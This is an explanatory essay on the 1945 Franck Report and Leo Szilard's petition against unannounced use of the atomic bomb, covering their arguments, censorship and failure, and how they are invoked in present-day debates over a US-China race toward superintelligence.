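# The 1945 Franck Report and Szilard petition as analogies in AI race debates

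## What did the Franck Report say about an arms race?

The Franck Report was a secret memorandum that seven scientists on the American atomic bomb programme sent to their government in June 1945, two months before the bombing of Hiroshima. They predicted a nuclear arms race and advised against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. In July, one of the seven, the physicist Leo Szilard, followed it with a petition to President Truman. Both documents now come up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who want the United States to build the most powerful AI first take the bomb programme as their model, while their opponents point to the scientists who dissented.

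An AI race is a competition between companies or states, above all the United States and China, to reach the most powerful AI first. The goal is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual work. A Manhattan Project for AI would be a large effort by the US government, alone or leading the companies, to get there before rivals. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, asked for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons,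 *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, a Common Dreams reply to a similar call from his department, quotes Szilard's petition to argue against the idea.

### Chicago in June 1945

The Manhattan Project was the secret US programme, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Britain had started its own bomb programme earlier, then brought its expertise to the American one as a junior partner, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). Fear of a German bomb drove the work. Franck, Hughes and colleagues wrote in *The Franck Report* (1945) that the scientists lived in "constant apprehension" of what German physicists might achieve "to the last day of the European war", though the German effort had not got far. The project continued after Germany surrendered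 in May 1945, with Japan as the only remaining target.

The project's Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, at the University of Chicago worked on producing the explosive material for the bomb's core. Its scientists had started up the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. By June 1945 the most urgent work was at the weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico. *Nuclear Time Capsule* (Vaynman, 2005) describes how work in Chicago had slowed, which gave people there time to think about what came next.

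On 1 June the Interim Committee, the group under Secretary of War Henry Stimson that advised Truman on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist Arthur Compton brought the news to Chicago. Soon afterwards, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), a committee formed under James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics. Its other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Szilard. Rabinowitch drafted the report, and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan. The committee finished on 11 June, and Franck took the report to Washington the next day, where the government's advisers rejected its recommendations.

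### Why an American lead would not bring safety

The Franck Report began by arguing that although science had often provided protection against the weapons it created, scientists could not promise such protection against nuclear weapons. It would have to come from "the political organization of the world". The report then considered how the United States might try to stay safe on its own.

The Franck Report argued that secrecy might preserve the American lead for a while, but that it would be foolish to expect it to protect the country for "more than a few years". The basic physics was common knowledge, and British scientists knew as much as the Americans did, apart from some engineering processes. The French would catch up quickly on the science. Soviet physicists had understood the essentials in 1940 and had enough experience to retrace the American steps "within a few years", despite any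 attempt to hide them. Once peace came, the project's own people would also scatter to universities and keep working on closely related problems.

The Franck Report argued that buying up the uranium would not help either. Western powers controlled the largest known deposits, but not the old mines in Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union was already mining radium on its own territory. The Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land, so the chance that it had no large uranium reserves was too small to build a security policy on. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, was basing policy on a similar assumption. The historian Wellerstein (2012) writes in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that Groves had worked hard to secretly secure the world's thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into bomb material. Groves considered control of ores even more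 important to an American monopoly than secrecy.

The remaining advantage was industrial strength, which had just won the war in Europe. The committee granted that the United States could outproduce any other country, but argued that this would only give it more and bigger bombs. An enemy who feared being "outnumbered and outgunned" would have more reason to strike first and without warning. He could plant "infernal machines" in every major American city ahead of time and set them off together. Retaliation would depend on aircraft, and would do less harm to a country whose people and factories lay far apart. The committee estimated that within ten years a bomb weighing less than a ton might destroy over ten square miles of a city, and that a nation with ten tons of atomic explosive to spare for a surprise attack could wipe out industry and most of the population across 500 square miles or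 more. The only defence it could find for a country without an agreement was to break up its big cities and disperse people and factories. The committee knew this was a drastic proposal, and wrote that it included it to show what the alternative to an agreement would look like.

This part of the reasoning has held up least well. It assumed that a well-prepared first strike could leave the victim unable to retaliate in kind, which was reasonable for bombers in 1945. Missile submarines later made retaliation very hard to prevent. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state has a secure second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. The arms race did happen, but it did not lead to the surprise attack that the committee expected.

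### Two cases, and a demonstration in only one of them

The Franck Report argued that if secrecy, control of ore and industrial strength could not protect the United States, only an international agreement could. It held that every great power would want one, including the Soviet Union, whose leaders would also "shudder" at the thought of losing Moscow and Leningrad. In its view, the obstacle was "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement". How the United States first showed the bomb to the world was therefore of "great, perhaps fateful importance".

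The Franck Report argued that an unannounced attack on a Japanese city was the worst way to reveal the bomb. If the United States secretly prepared and suddenly released a weapon as indiscriminate as the German rockets and "a million times more destructive", other nations, including allies, would find it hard to trust the country when it then proposed to abolish such weapons by treaty. The committee compared the bomb with poison gas, which the United States held in large stocks but did not use. Polls showed that the public would disapprove of using gas even to shorten the war against Japan. The committee also doubted that the first few bombs would break Japan's will to fight, given that ordinary bombing was already burning down its major cities.

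From there the advice depended on how likely an agreement was.

The Franck Report argued that if international control was achievable, the United States should demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. It could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." The committee accepted that the bomb might still be used on Japan after that, if the United Nations and the American public approved, and perhaps only after an ultimatum to surrender or to evacuate the target area.

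The Franck Report argued that if international control was unlikely, the case for using the bomb was weaker, "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". Without an agreement, revealing the bomb would give a "flying start" to an unlimited arms race, and a country that was ahead should want the race to begin as late as possible. The project was about to learn how to make bomb material from common uranium and thorium, which could yield a substantial stockpile within five or six years. Until then, it was better for other nations to join the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork". Without an agreement, even a demonstration on an empty island might be a mistake, since it would confirm to everyone that the bomb worked.

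The committee thought waiting made sense only if the American programme kept growing in the meantime. If Congress and the public would not pay for it without seeing a demonstration, enough information might leak out during the delay to start other countries on their own programmes while the American one stalled. Continued secret work might also make other nations more suspicious and an agreement harder to reach later.

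The report's advice for the pessimistic case is about how to win an arms race, and anyone who quotes the report against racing as such has to account for this advice. The advice is also hard to reconcile with the earlier pages. The committee thought secrecy would protect the country for no more than a few years, but the plan to wait needed five or six. The two are consistent only if uncertainty about whether a bomb could work slowed other governments down, even when their physicists knew the theory. The committee gave no evidence that foreign leaders would respond this way.

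### Counting uranium by the pound

International control, in the Franck Report, meant an agreement that kept nations from building atomic weapons freely and used inspectors to verify compliance. "No paper agreement can be sufficient," Franck and colleagues wrote, because no country could stake its existence on other countries' signatures. The report said that any attempt to obstruct the inspectors should count as withdrawal from the agreement.

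The Franck Report described two levels of control. The simpler was to ration uranium ore. Resident agents of an international board would watch the mines, and each nation would receive too little ore to separate bomb material on a large scale. Rationing would also have ruled out nuclear power, but not the production of radioactive materials for science, medicine and industry. If nations trusted each other more, they could mine as much as they liked and submit to "exact bookkeeping on the fate of each pound of uranium mined". The committee noted that a pound of pure bomb material could be put through a reactor repeatedly to make more of it from thorium, so inspectors might have to keep accounts of thorium too.

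A country could still save up fuel for its power stations, break the treaty and turn the fuel into bombs. To address this, the committee relayed a suggestion called denaturing, which meant diluting the material with other isotopes (variants of the same element) so that it would burn in a reactor but not explode. A country that cheated would then need two or three years to develop a way of purifying it. The State Department's detailed plan for international control, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, treated denaturing as very promising, but other scientists soon attacked it as impractical. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that history has not borne the concept out. The plan also treated inspection as insufficient and proposed that an international authority own the dangerous facilities, which went well beyond what the Chicago committee had asked for. Vaynman credits the committee with a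 more durable point, that an agreement can work by controlling the supply of nuclear material.

### The forecasts and the Soviet bomb

Without an agreement, the committee expected a full-scale race to begin by "the morning after" the United States first showed that it had the bomb. It thought other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even.

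The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima and sooner than most American intelligence and military planners had expected. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the Franck Report among several scientists' warnings that proved more accurate than Groves's predictions. The committee's longer-term forecast is harder to assess, but the Soviet Union took longer to catch up than the committee thought. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did so in November 1955. Ten years after Hiroshima, the Soviet Union was about three years behind in the most advanced type of weapon and had far fewer of them.

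The committee was too cautious about the bomb's power. It expected an explosion equal to 20,000 tons of TNT "ten years hence", but the device that the Manhattan Project tested in New Mexico five weeks after the report had about that yield. The scientists in Chicago knew the physics and the materials, but knew less about Los Alamos's progress.

Senior officials as well as dissenters forecast an arms race. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime science, told Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years, that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials, and that too much secrecy could lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union. The Chicago committee's contribution was to connect that forecast with the coming decision about Japan.

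The committee had reasoned that competent physicists could repeat the work from published science. Soviet scientists also had stolen information, so the 1949 date of their test doesn't show how long the physics alone would have taken. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spying undermined the Manhattan Project's security. This spying supports the broader claim that secrecy would fail, although the committee gave no attention to espionage. It also seriously weakens the plan of waiting, which depended on rivals having to guess, because the most important rival had informants inside the project.

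The Soviet programme also predates Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe list the Soviet Union among the countries that began work on a bomb during the war, and say the American attacks accelerated that work. So first use did not start the race, if starting it means that nobody was working on a bomb before. The committee's wording was a little looser than the usual retelling. It wrote that an unannounced attack would "precipitate the race of armaments", and that a race would follow any revelation of the bomb, even a peaceful demonstration, unless effective control was in place. An acceleration after August 1945 is reasonably consistent with that wording. It gives much weaker support to the idea that a demonstration would have changed the outcome, since the Soviet Union was already working on a bomb and would have seen one explode either way.

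### What the censors removed

In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the army to declassify the report. Scientists in Chicago were campaigning for civilian rather than military control of atomic energy in the United States, and wanted to show that they had recognized the political problems before the bombs were dropped. The Manhattan Project's censors agreed on the condition that eight changes be made. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited, printed the altered text in May.

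Some of the changes had a plausible security motive. The censors removed mentions of thorium, and changed "a million times more destructive" to a thousand times, which Wellerstein thinks was probably to avoid hinting at the hydrogen bomb. But they also made changes with no plausible security motive. They cut the sentence about the "fateful importance" of how the world first learned of the bomb, the sentence warning that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of an agreement, and the closing appeal to treat the bomb as a matter of long-range policy. The committee had asked that the decision not be left to "military tacticians alone", and the censors changed that phrase to "considerations, merely, of military tactics". Congress was debating domestic control that winter, and officials were drafting the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Wellerstein finds it hard to avoid concluding that the motive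 was mostly political.

Someone deleted one sentence entirely, typing over it with rows of x's and then inking it out. It followed the explanation that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason for building the bomb so fast. Wellerstein found an original copy in the US National Archives and deciphered the line in 2014. The committee had feared that early, unannounced use "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany". He is sure of every word except "nascent".

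The censors' wording still circulates. Vaynman, writing for the Carnegie Endowment on the report's sixtieth anniversary, quotes their "thousand". Gene Dannen's online transcription of the original restores "million" and the political passages, but in place of the sentence about Germany it has only a note that a censor blotted it out.

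## What did Szilard's petition ask, and why did neither document change the decision?

Szilard had tried to take his worries to the White House even before he joined Franck's committee. He knew this could work because he had done it in 1939. The Hungarian-born Szilard left Berlin soon after Hitler took power in 1933. Later that year, in London, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. After German chemists discovered that uranium splits, he feared that Germany would get a bomb first. In the summer of 1939 he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, urging the government to act on atomic research. Albert Einstein signed it, and the economist Alexander Sachs delivered it in October.

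Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, credits Szilard with starting the Manhattan Project through this letter. Szilard's account in *Reminiscences* (1968) is more modest. Roosevelt appointed a committee, and an army colonel on it grudgingly promised $2,000 for graphite. Then nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium until the spring of 1940. The work stayed a low priority until British scientists argued that a uranium bomb was practical.

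### A trip to South Carolina

By the spring of 1945 Germany was nearly beaten, and Szilard no longer saw the purpose of working on the bomb. He wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt that warned of an atomic arms race with Russia, suggested delaying use of the bomb and called for international control. Einstein wrote him a letter of introduction, although secrecy rules kept Szilard from explaining his concerns to Einstein. Eleanor Roosevelt offered Szilard an appointment for 8 May, but the president died on 12 April.

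Truman's office sent Szilard instead to James Byrnes, a private citizen in Spartanburg, South Carolina, who was about to become Secretary of State. Szilard visited him in late May with two colleagues. Szilard recalled that Byrnes had heard from Groves that Russia had no uranium. By his account, Byrnes also thought that Congress would want to see something for its two billion dollars, and that a show of American military power might make Russia easier to manage in Eastern Europe. Szilard was "completely flabbergasted" by the last idea, because he feared an arms race that could destroy both countries.

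Szilard later conceded much of Byrnes's point about Congress. He said that keeping the bomb secret until the government had a policy would have been useless, because the government would not have made one without pressure. This reasoning also counts against the Franck Report's fallback plan of staying silent and waiting.

The army was furious about the trip. By Szilard's account, Compton set up Franck's committee to calm things down.

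### Two drafts of a petition

At the start of July, Szilard believed that he could no longer stop the bombing, but he wanted the scientists to go on record against it. The Franck Report had argued mostly from national interest, while Szilard told colleagues in the letter accompanying his petition that it was based on "purely moral considerations" (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). He wrote that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though those Germans would have risked their lives by speaking up, whereas the scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors.

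The 3 July draft of *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". It described them as a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities", and said that American air raids on Japan already used methods that Americans had condemned when Germany bombed England. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed, but hardly any chemists did. When Szilard asked them why, some said that the only question was whether using the bomb would lead to fewer deaths than continuing the war without it. Others said they would sign something milder.

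*A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), the final version dated 17 July, left out an earlier draft's references to the annihilation of cities and its comparison with German bombing. It added a warning about rival powers holding such weapons without any control, and stated that America's lead brought an "obligation of restraint". It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. If Japan did refuse, the petition asked him to decide the question himself in light of the moral responsibilities involved.

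The final petition accepts that the country might, "in certain circumstances, find itself forced to resort to" atomic bombs, so it does not oppose their use outright. Even the July 3 draft had allowed for reconsidering the question if Japan rejected public terms. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) therefore overstates the change when it says that Szilard's original proposal was to avoid use at all costs.

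Neither version of the petition asks for a demonstration, although popular retellings often conflate it with the Franck Report. When Szilard submitted the petition, he explained that some signers feared any early demonstration would start a race with Russia, while others thought withholding one would make other nations distrustful.

### Did the Potsdam Declaration meet the condition?

On 26 July the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which publicly demanded that Japan surrender. Its terms were occupation, disarmament, trials for war criminals, the loss of the empire, the return of soldiers to peaceful lives at home and, in time, a government that the Japanese people chose freely. Japan's prime minister dismissed the Declaration two days later.

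On a loose reading, that meets the petition's condition, because the terms were public and Japan refused them. But the petition required the terms to be public "in detail", and the Declaration did not say whether Japan could keep its emperor. The omission was deliberate. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, shows that officials fought over the point for weeks. The draft that reached Truman promised that Japan could keep the emperor, and Byrnes was inclined to remove the promise. Assistant Secretary of War John McCloy had warned in June that, without it, those who knew Japan best saw "very little likelihood of acceptance". The historian Herbert Bix thinks that Japan's leaders would probably not have surrendered even with the promise.

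The petition did not mention the emperor or ask the government to tell Japan about the bomb, so the Declaration could leave out both without breaking the petition's condition. The timing is harder to reconcile with that condition, because the army's order to drop the bombs is dated 25 July, the day before the Declaration. The attack was therefore already set to go ahead unless Japan surrendered.

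The request that Truman weigh the moral responsibilities fared worse. In his Potsdam diary he called the targets "military objectives". Burr notes that the historians Barton Bernstein and Richard Frank read this as a sign that Truman either did not understand the weapon or was deceiving himself.

### Seventy names in Chicago

The archival copies of the 17 July petition carry 70 names, including Szilard's, all from the Met Lab. The signers include Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, and the laboratory's assistant director, along with junior chemists and research assistants.

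Wigner took Szilard's petition to Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, where officers stopped it from circulating because it implied that a usable bomb existed. Sixty-seven people there signed a different text, which asked the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it "without restriction", and to give Japan time to consider. Gest, one of the signers, found the text in the National Archives decades later. Another petition in the same file, dated 13 July, has 18 signatures.

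Gest writes that all the versions carried essentially the same message, but only the Oak Ridge text, which he signed, clearly asks for a demonstration first, as people now remember the scientists wanting. The separate texts also explain much of the confusion over how many people signed. Burr gives about 68 signers, and the museum gives a range of 65 to 150. Totals near 150 come from adding together the signers of different petitions.

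### One poll, several majorities

The petition caused enough argument at the Met Lab that its director, Farrington Daniels, polled 150 of the lab's scientists in July, giving them five options.

| Option | Share |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a quick surrender | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
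| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in combat | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in this war | 2% |

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's subordinate, added the top two rows and reported that 61 per cent favoured military use. Gest prefers to add the second and third rows, which gives 72 per cent for a demonstration followed by another chance to surrender. Counting every kind of demonstration gives 83 per cent. All these majorities depend on the 46 per cent who chose the second row, and nobody can be sure what they meant. A "military demonstration in Japan" could be an explosion over an empty bay or the destruction of a naval base with everyone in it. The phrase "before full use" hints that the demonstration would already be a partial use.

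Compton wrote that he also preferred this option, a month after he had joined in advising that there was no acceptable alternative to direct military use. He may well have seen no conflict between the two positions. The poll results are clearer for the most extreme options. Only 15 per cent wanted the bomb used purely as the military thought best, and only 13 per cent ruled out using it in combat.

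### Five days in June

Compton sent the Franck Report to Stimson on 12 June with a note that raised doubts about its recommendations but urged him to study it. The Scientific Panel that advised the Interim Committee replied on 16 June. Its four members were the physicists Compton himself, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) reported that scientists disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, and others stressed saving American lives. The panel sided with the second group, writing, "We can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war."

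The Panel did accept part of the worry about trust. It advised telling Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, about the weapon before using it, and asking for their ideas on cooperation. On 21 June the Interim Committee stood by its 1 June advice to target a war plant with other buildings around it. It also recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the project at their coming meeting.

Szilard said he did not know whether the report reached Stimson's desk, but Burr includes a memorandum of 26 June to Stimson from his assistant, George Harrison, summarising its main arguments. The next day Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, broke with his colleagues and asked for a warning to Japan.

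The Franck Report failed because officials briefly considered its case and rejected it. They had also largely made up their minds before it existed. According to *The Interim Committee Report*, Stimson briefed Truman on the committee's views on 6 June, five days before Franck's group finished. Gordon Arneson, the committee's secretary, recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Stimson "never really wavered" in thinking that the bomb should be used. A wartime agreement required Britain's consent, which it gave on 4 July, the date on Szilard's cover letter.

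### Who held the petition back?

The petition never reached the White House. Szilard wanted to send it there directly, but Franck and others would sign only if it went through official channels. He agreed, "to my regret", as he put it, and gave it to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Nichols on 24 July with the poll results and asked him to act quickly. Nichols sent everything to Groves the next day.

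Archival records show that Groves shared responsibility for the handling of the petition, although a popular account by WGBH says that he had it classified and made sure the president did not see it. Nichols recommended forwarding it to Truman "with the proper comments" to keep the scientists within official channels, and claimed that the papers as a whole supported the existing plans. Groves then kept the petition for a week. His office delivered it to Stimson's on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima.

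The petition stopped at Stimson's office. In a memorandum of May 1946, which Gest reproduces, Arneson wrote that sending the papers on would serve "no useful purpose" because the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to speak through the Scientific Panel, and the president was out of the country. Arneson did not name the person who decided this, but Gest says that Harrison put the petition in the secret file. The museum and, at one point, Gest say that Stimson was still in Europe, but in a note on the memorandum Gest writes that he was back by 30 July. So Groves caused the delay, and Stimson's office made the final choice not to send the petition on, though there is no record that Stimson himself read it.

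Delivering the petition to Truman probably would not have changed much. Bernstein holds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, and Robert Norris calls Truman's decision one "not to override previous plans". Wellerstein titled a 2025 article "Truman Never Ordered the Use of the Atomic Bombs". Even Gest, who laments that the petition never reached the president, thinks the momentum was too great by 1945. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin, however, think Truman made a real choice.

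### The case for going ahead

Defending the bombing in 1947, Stimson wrote that the United States had to give the emperor and his military advisers "a tremendous shock" to get a genuine surrender, and that this would save many times the lives it took, Japanese as well as American. Historians still dispute how many people an invasion would have killed and whether the war would have ended without one. But officials in July 1945 did not know that Japan would surrender in August, and people were dying every week the war continued.

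A demonstration also carried risks. In April Groves had expected one bomb around 1 August and another, of a different design, later that month. Exploding one in a desert would have used up much of the supply, and a dud in front of Japanese observers could have stiffened resistance. The Panel also gave an argument that critics often leave out. Some scientists thought military use would improve international prospects, because they cared more about preventing war than about abolishing one weapon.

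Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos and a friend of Szilard's, objected to the petition itself. He wrote to Szilard in July that the accident of having worked out this dreadful thing did not give scientists a voice in how to use it. The Panel argued similarly that it had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems, although it had just recommended direct military use. Teller did not circulate the petition at Los Alamos. He later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it and that he was ashamed to have listened. Sherwin has pointed to evidence that Teller and Oppenheimer never disagreed.

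Szilard's cover letter contains a good answer to Teller. The public did not know that the bomb existed, so the people working on it were the only citizens who could form an opinion. On this view, their special duty came from the secrecy and would end once everyone knew about the bomb. This argument gives them a reason to speak, but does not show that their judgement about Japan was better than Stimson's.

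### After Hiroshima

Szilard tried to publish the petition in August 1945, and Groves had it reclassified as secret. An intelligence officer explained that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The government did not release it until the late 1950s.

Groves also looked for grounds to punish Szilard, and wrote to Churchill's science adviser for evidence that Szilard had leaked secrets. The museum places this after the bombing, but Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, dates the letter to 4 July. Nothing came of it, but junior signers had less protection. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, found two later lists in the same archive file that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date they left the project. He concludes that officials probably used the lists for retaliation. That is plausible, but many wartime staff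 left in those years anyway. According to the museum, few signers stayed in weapons work, either because they did not want to or because they could not get a security clearance.

The scientists had more success once the bomb was public. In autumn 1945 the War Department tried to get a bill on atomic energy through Congress after a single day of hearings. Szilard told the newspapers, lobbied in Washington with the physicist Edward Condon, and helped force another day of hearings, at which he testified against the bill while Oppenheimer and Compton spoke for it. Some of the Chicago scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge. This time the scientists had support from the press and members of Congress, as well as some experienced political advice.

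The scientists did not get international control. At a conference in Chicago soon after Hiroshima, Joseph Weiner, a former government official, predicted that there would be no agreement on inspection and that Russia would sooner or later have the bomb. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, international ownership would have started at the mines, and the United States would eventually have given up its monopoly. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch's version added punishments that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until it was satisfied that the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and rejected the plan.

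The Franck committee had warned that a surprise attack would destroy the trust that such an agreement needed. The failure of the Baruch Plan is consistent with that warning but is weak evidence for it. The American and Soviet governments disagreed over vetoes, inspectors on Soviet soil and who would disarm first, and they would have had to settle those disputes even if the United States had demonstrated the bomb in the desert instead.

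## Do the 1945 warnings count against an AI race?

Supporters of an AI race also tell Szilard's story, but they usually stop before 1945. The best known is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Aschenbrenner (2024) guessed that only a few hundred people, mainly at AI companies and around San Francisco, could see what was coming, and wrote that they might "go down in history like Szilard and Oppenheimer and Teller". His chapter on government involvement, *IV. The Project*, describes how colleagues mocked Szilard's early appeals for secrecy and how slowly the US government acted after the 1939 letter to Roosevelt. His account of Szilard ends in December 1941, when the full-scale effort to build a bomb began.

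Aschenbrenner expects that a lead of months in superintelligence could decide a war. He thinks that AI companies cannot protect it from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should hold that much power. He therefore expects the government to take charge, perhaps through a joint venture like its defence contracts with Boeing, and to bring in allied democracies. He also values a lead for safety, because a country that is well ahead can delay its next training run for a few months if safety tests look bad, while companies in close competition might press on.

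He presents this mainly as a forecast that a government project will start by 2027 or 2028, whether or not people want it. But he also calls it the only sane option, so he is recommending it.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project-like programme in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*. This was the top recommendation of 32, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a project, cites both Aschenbrenner and the Commission. The study claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab.

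### The Genesis Mission

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in November, calls for a national effort comparable "in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. The order says that America is in a race for dominance in AI, but it sets up a programme for using AI in science. The Energy Department connects government supercomputers, data and laboratories, trains scientific models, and works with universities and companies. The aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade.

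The Department of Energy chose 26 challenges for the Genesis Mission. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, objected in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that the Manhattan Project had one goal. By October 2026 the mission had 297 projects, and the department described the newest as work on "Super Intelligence (SI) for science" in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The work is less like Aschenbrenner's project than the name suggests. One of the main early awards put $60 million into using AI to develop nuclear plants and make them safer and cheaper, according to the news agency ANI in *US DOE Unveils 278 AI-Driven Science Projects Under Genesis Mission* (2026).

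The mission is also small by wartime standards. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) describes contributions from several agencies. The Manhattan Project at its peak took 0.4 per cent of US GDP, which The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts at about $100 billion today. Stargate, a private data-centre venture, planned to invest roughly that much each year. So AI attracts money on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but companies are spending it. Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, has had to deny reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

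The Commission now gives more weight to other priorities. In August 2026 its vice chair, Michael Kuiken, called a national data strategy its most important recommendation, according to a Reuters story that the Chinese news site Guancha relayed in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). The Commission's annual report in November made 30 recommendations, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) identifies AI, chips and data security as its focus. US policy in 2026 aims to stay ahead of China in AI generally. Aschenbrenner's project has not started, although his window for it runs to 2028.

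### Was anyone else sprinting?

The researcher Haydn Belfield argued in 2022 that the scientists who built the atomic bomb were wrong to think they were in a race. They feared a German bomb, but in June 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a large programme. The German leaders expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. Belfield sees the same mistake in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. A new estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty American missiles. In both cases, he argues, a false alarm sped up the development of a dangerous technology. He wants people to check that a rival is really racing before they call for faster development, by looking for government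 spending, large computing sites and researchers who suddenly stop publishing.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, partly supports this history. He counts five major powers that tried to develop a bomb during the war, but the American commitment was far larger than any other. The Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943.

Nobody on the Allied side could be sure of this at the time, as Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), and Germany had been the centre of modern physics. Belfield accepts that the scientists' choice was arguably right given what they knew. It is also unclear how much harm the mistake did. Belfield thinks the American sprint may have brought the bomb forward by a decade. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* suggests that without the Manhattan Project the bomb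 would have come only several years later, and that several countries would then probably have built it at about the same time. It is hard to say whether that would have been safer.

China's AI effort in 2026 is real, and much closer to the American frontier than Germany's atomic effort was in 1942. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They found that American businesses already use these models widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that state policy and capital are behind their spread. At a hearing in June, witnesses said that Chinese economic espionage now targets AI (Magnier, 2026).

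The congressional committees describe a Chinese strategy of making other countries dependent on Chinese models. They also attribute much of China's apparent progress to capabilities that its developers extracted from American models. The Commission's August report, as relayed by Guancha, describes a push to collect industrial data and bring AI into factories, transport, finance and medicine. Committees this worried about China have good reason to publicise a state sprint to superintelligence if they can show one. The committees' report has a classified annex, so the public evidence may be incomplete. Still, Chinese developers give away nearly their best models, which would be odd in a secret race for a decisive weapon.

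On the public evidence, China competes hard but does not meet Belfield's test for a sprint. If China changed its plan, though, the United States might have less time to notice than it would have had with Germany. Germany in 1942 was years from a bomb and could not have caught up quickly, whereas a country with models near the frontier might be able to.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Gideon Futerman, a researcher at Oxford, has a different objection to *Situational Awareness*. He thinks Aschenbrenner is helping to create the race he claims to be forecasting. Futerman uses securitisation theory, which studies how people make extraordinary measures acceptable by presenting an issue as a threat to survival. It matters whose survival they invoke. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied ten cases of possible threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate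 change, and found that great powers tended to fail to deal with such threats when they put national survival ahead of humanity's.

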